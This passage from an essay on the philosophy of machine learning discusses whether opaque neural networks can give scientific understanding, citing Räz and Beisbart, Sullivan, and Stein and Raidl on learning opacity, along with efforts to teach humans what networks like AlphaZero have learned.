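The philosophers Räz and Beisbart reject the comparison between networks and factorials. Factorials follow a short rule, but nobody has such a rule for recognising handwritten digits. There are about 10^236 black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and researchers know the right answer only for the few that someone has labelled. They can't state the network's own function in a usable form either, because it is too complicated to reason about.

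Räz and Beisbart also doubt that researchers know enough about which features a network uses. Sullivan relies partly on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. But each map describes the network's behaviour only near one image, and Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that some popular kinds of map change too little when the model or its training data change.

Their last objection is that no theory explains why networks generalise so well. This makes the networks' predictive success a brute fact, which they consider a poor basis for explaining anything else. They accept that a network can provide understanding in a weak sense, such as some knowledge of a subject, but not that it can explain why something happens.

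Sullivan later gave opacity a larger role in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), arguing that a model needs both stronger outside evidence and more transparency when the risks of being wrong are greater. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions Sullivan's account and treats networks as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its cause. Kepler's ellipses are a classic example of such a model.

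The orbit experiments support part of each view. To predict where a planet will be next month, we only need to test the network on new orbits, not look inside it. To explain why the planet moves as it does, we need to know whether the network relies on a force or an ellipse. Sullivan accepts that it matters which high-level features a model relies on, but researchers disagree about what those features are in Vafa and colleagues' transformer. But Lemos and colleagues extracted a law and tested it without any general theory of why networks generalise, so the lack of such a theory is less of an obstacle than Räz and Beisbart suggest.

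### Opacity in the learning process

Even researchers who can record every step of training find it hard to understand. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that this is because training has three properties of complex natural systems:

- **Sensitivity to the start.** Changing only the spread of the random initial weights can decide whether a network learns at all.
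- **Feedback.** The update to each weight depends on all the other weights, and in turn affects their next updates. Researchers therefore rarely have a usable equation for the whole process and have to rely on experiments, with all the usual problems of statistical inference.
- **Sensitivity to the data.** In one experiment, changing a single training image too slightly for anyone to see altered the predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

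As a result, even experts often cannot predict how a change will affect training. Networks could not learn as they do without these properties, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be impossible to remove.

This argument is convincing for the details of training but not for its broad patterns. Forecasters can't predict the weather on a given day next year, but they understand the seasons. Similarly, researchers can use the step size to predict roughly where sharpness will settle, and Varma and colleagues correctly predicted ungrokking. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for a coarser level of description.

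An unpredictable training process can still produce a network that people can interpret. Nobody could have predicted which five frequencies Nanda and colleagues' network would use for modular addition, but the researchers could still work out its algorithm afterwards. Lemos and colleagues restarted training when a run got stuck in a poor solution.

### Teaching people what a network has learned

A law extracted from a network might be correct and still make no sense to people. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a book excerpt by the reporter Grace Huckins, describes the views of Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen. Krenn expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", because the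 aim of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he also thinks that new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

Been Kim of Google DeepMind tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that far outplays any human. The grandmasters solved puzzles based on board positions instead of reading explanations. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind the program's moves. It is hard to judge how fully they understood these ideas, since a player can learn to find good moves without being able to explain them.

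The method may not transfer to science. Chess puzzles have no obvious scientific equivalent, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a method they could use but not fully explain to colleagues.
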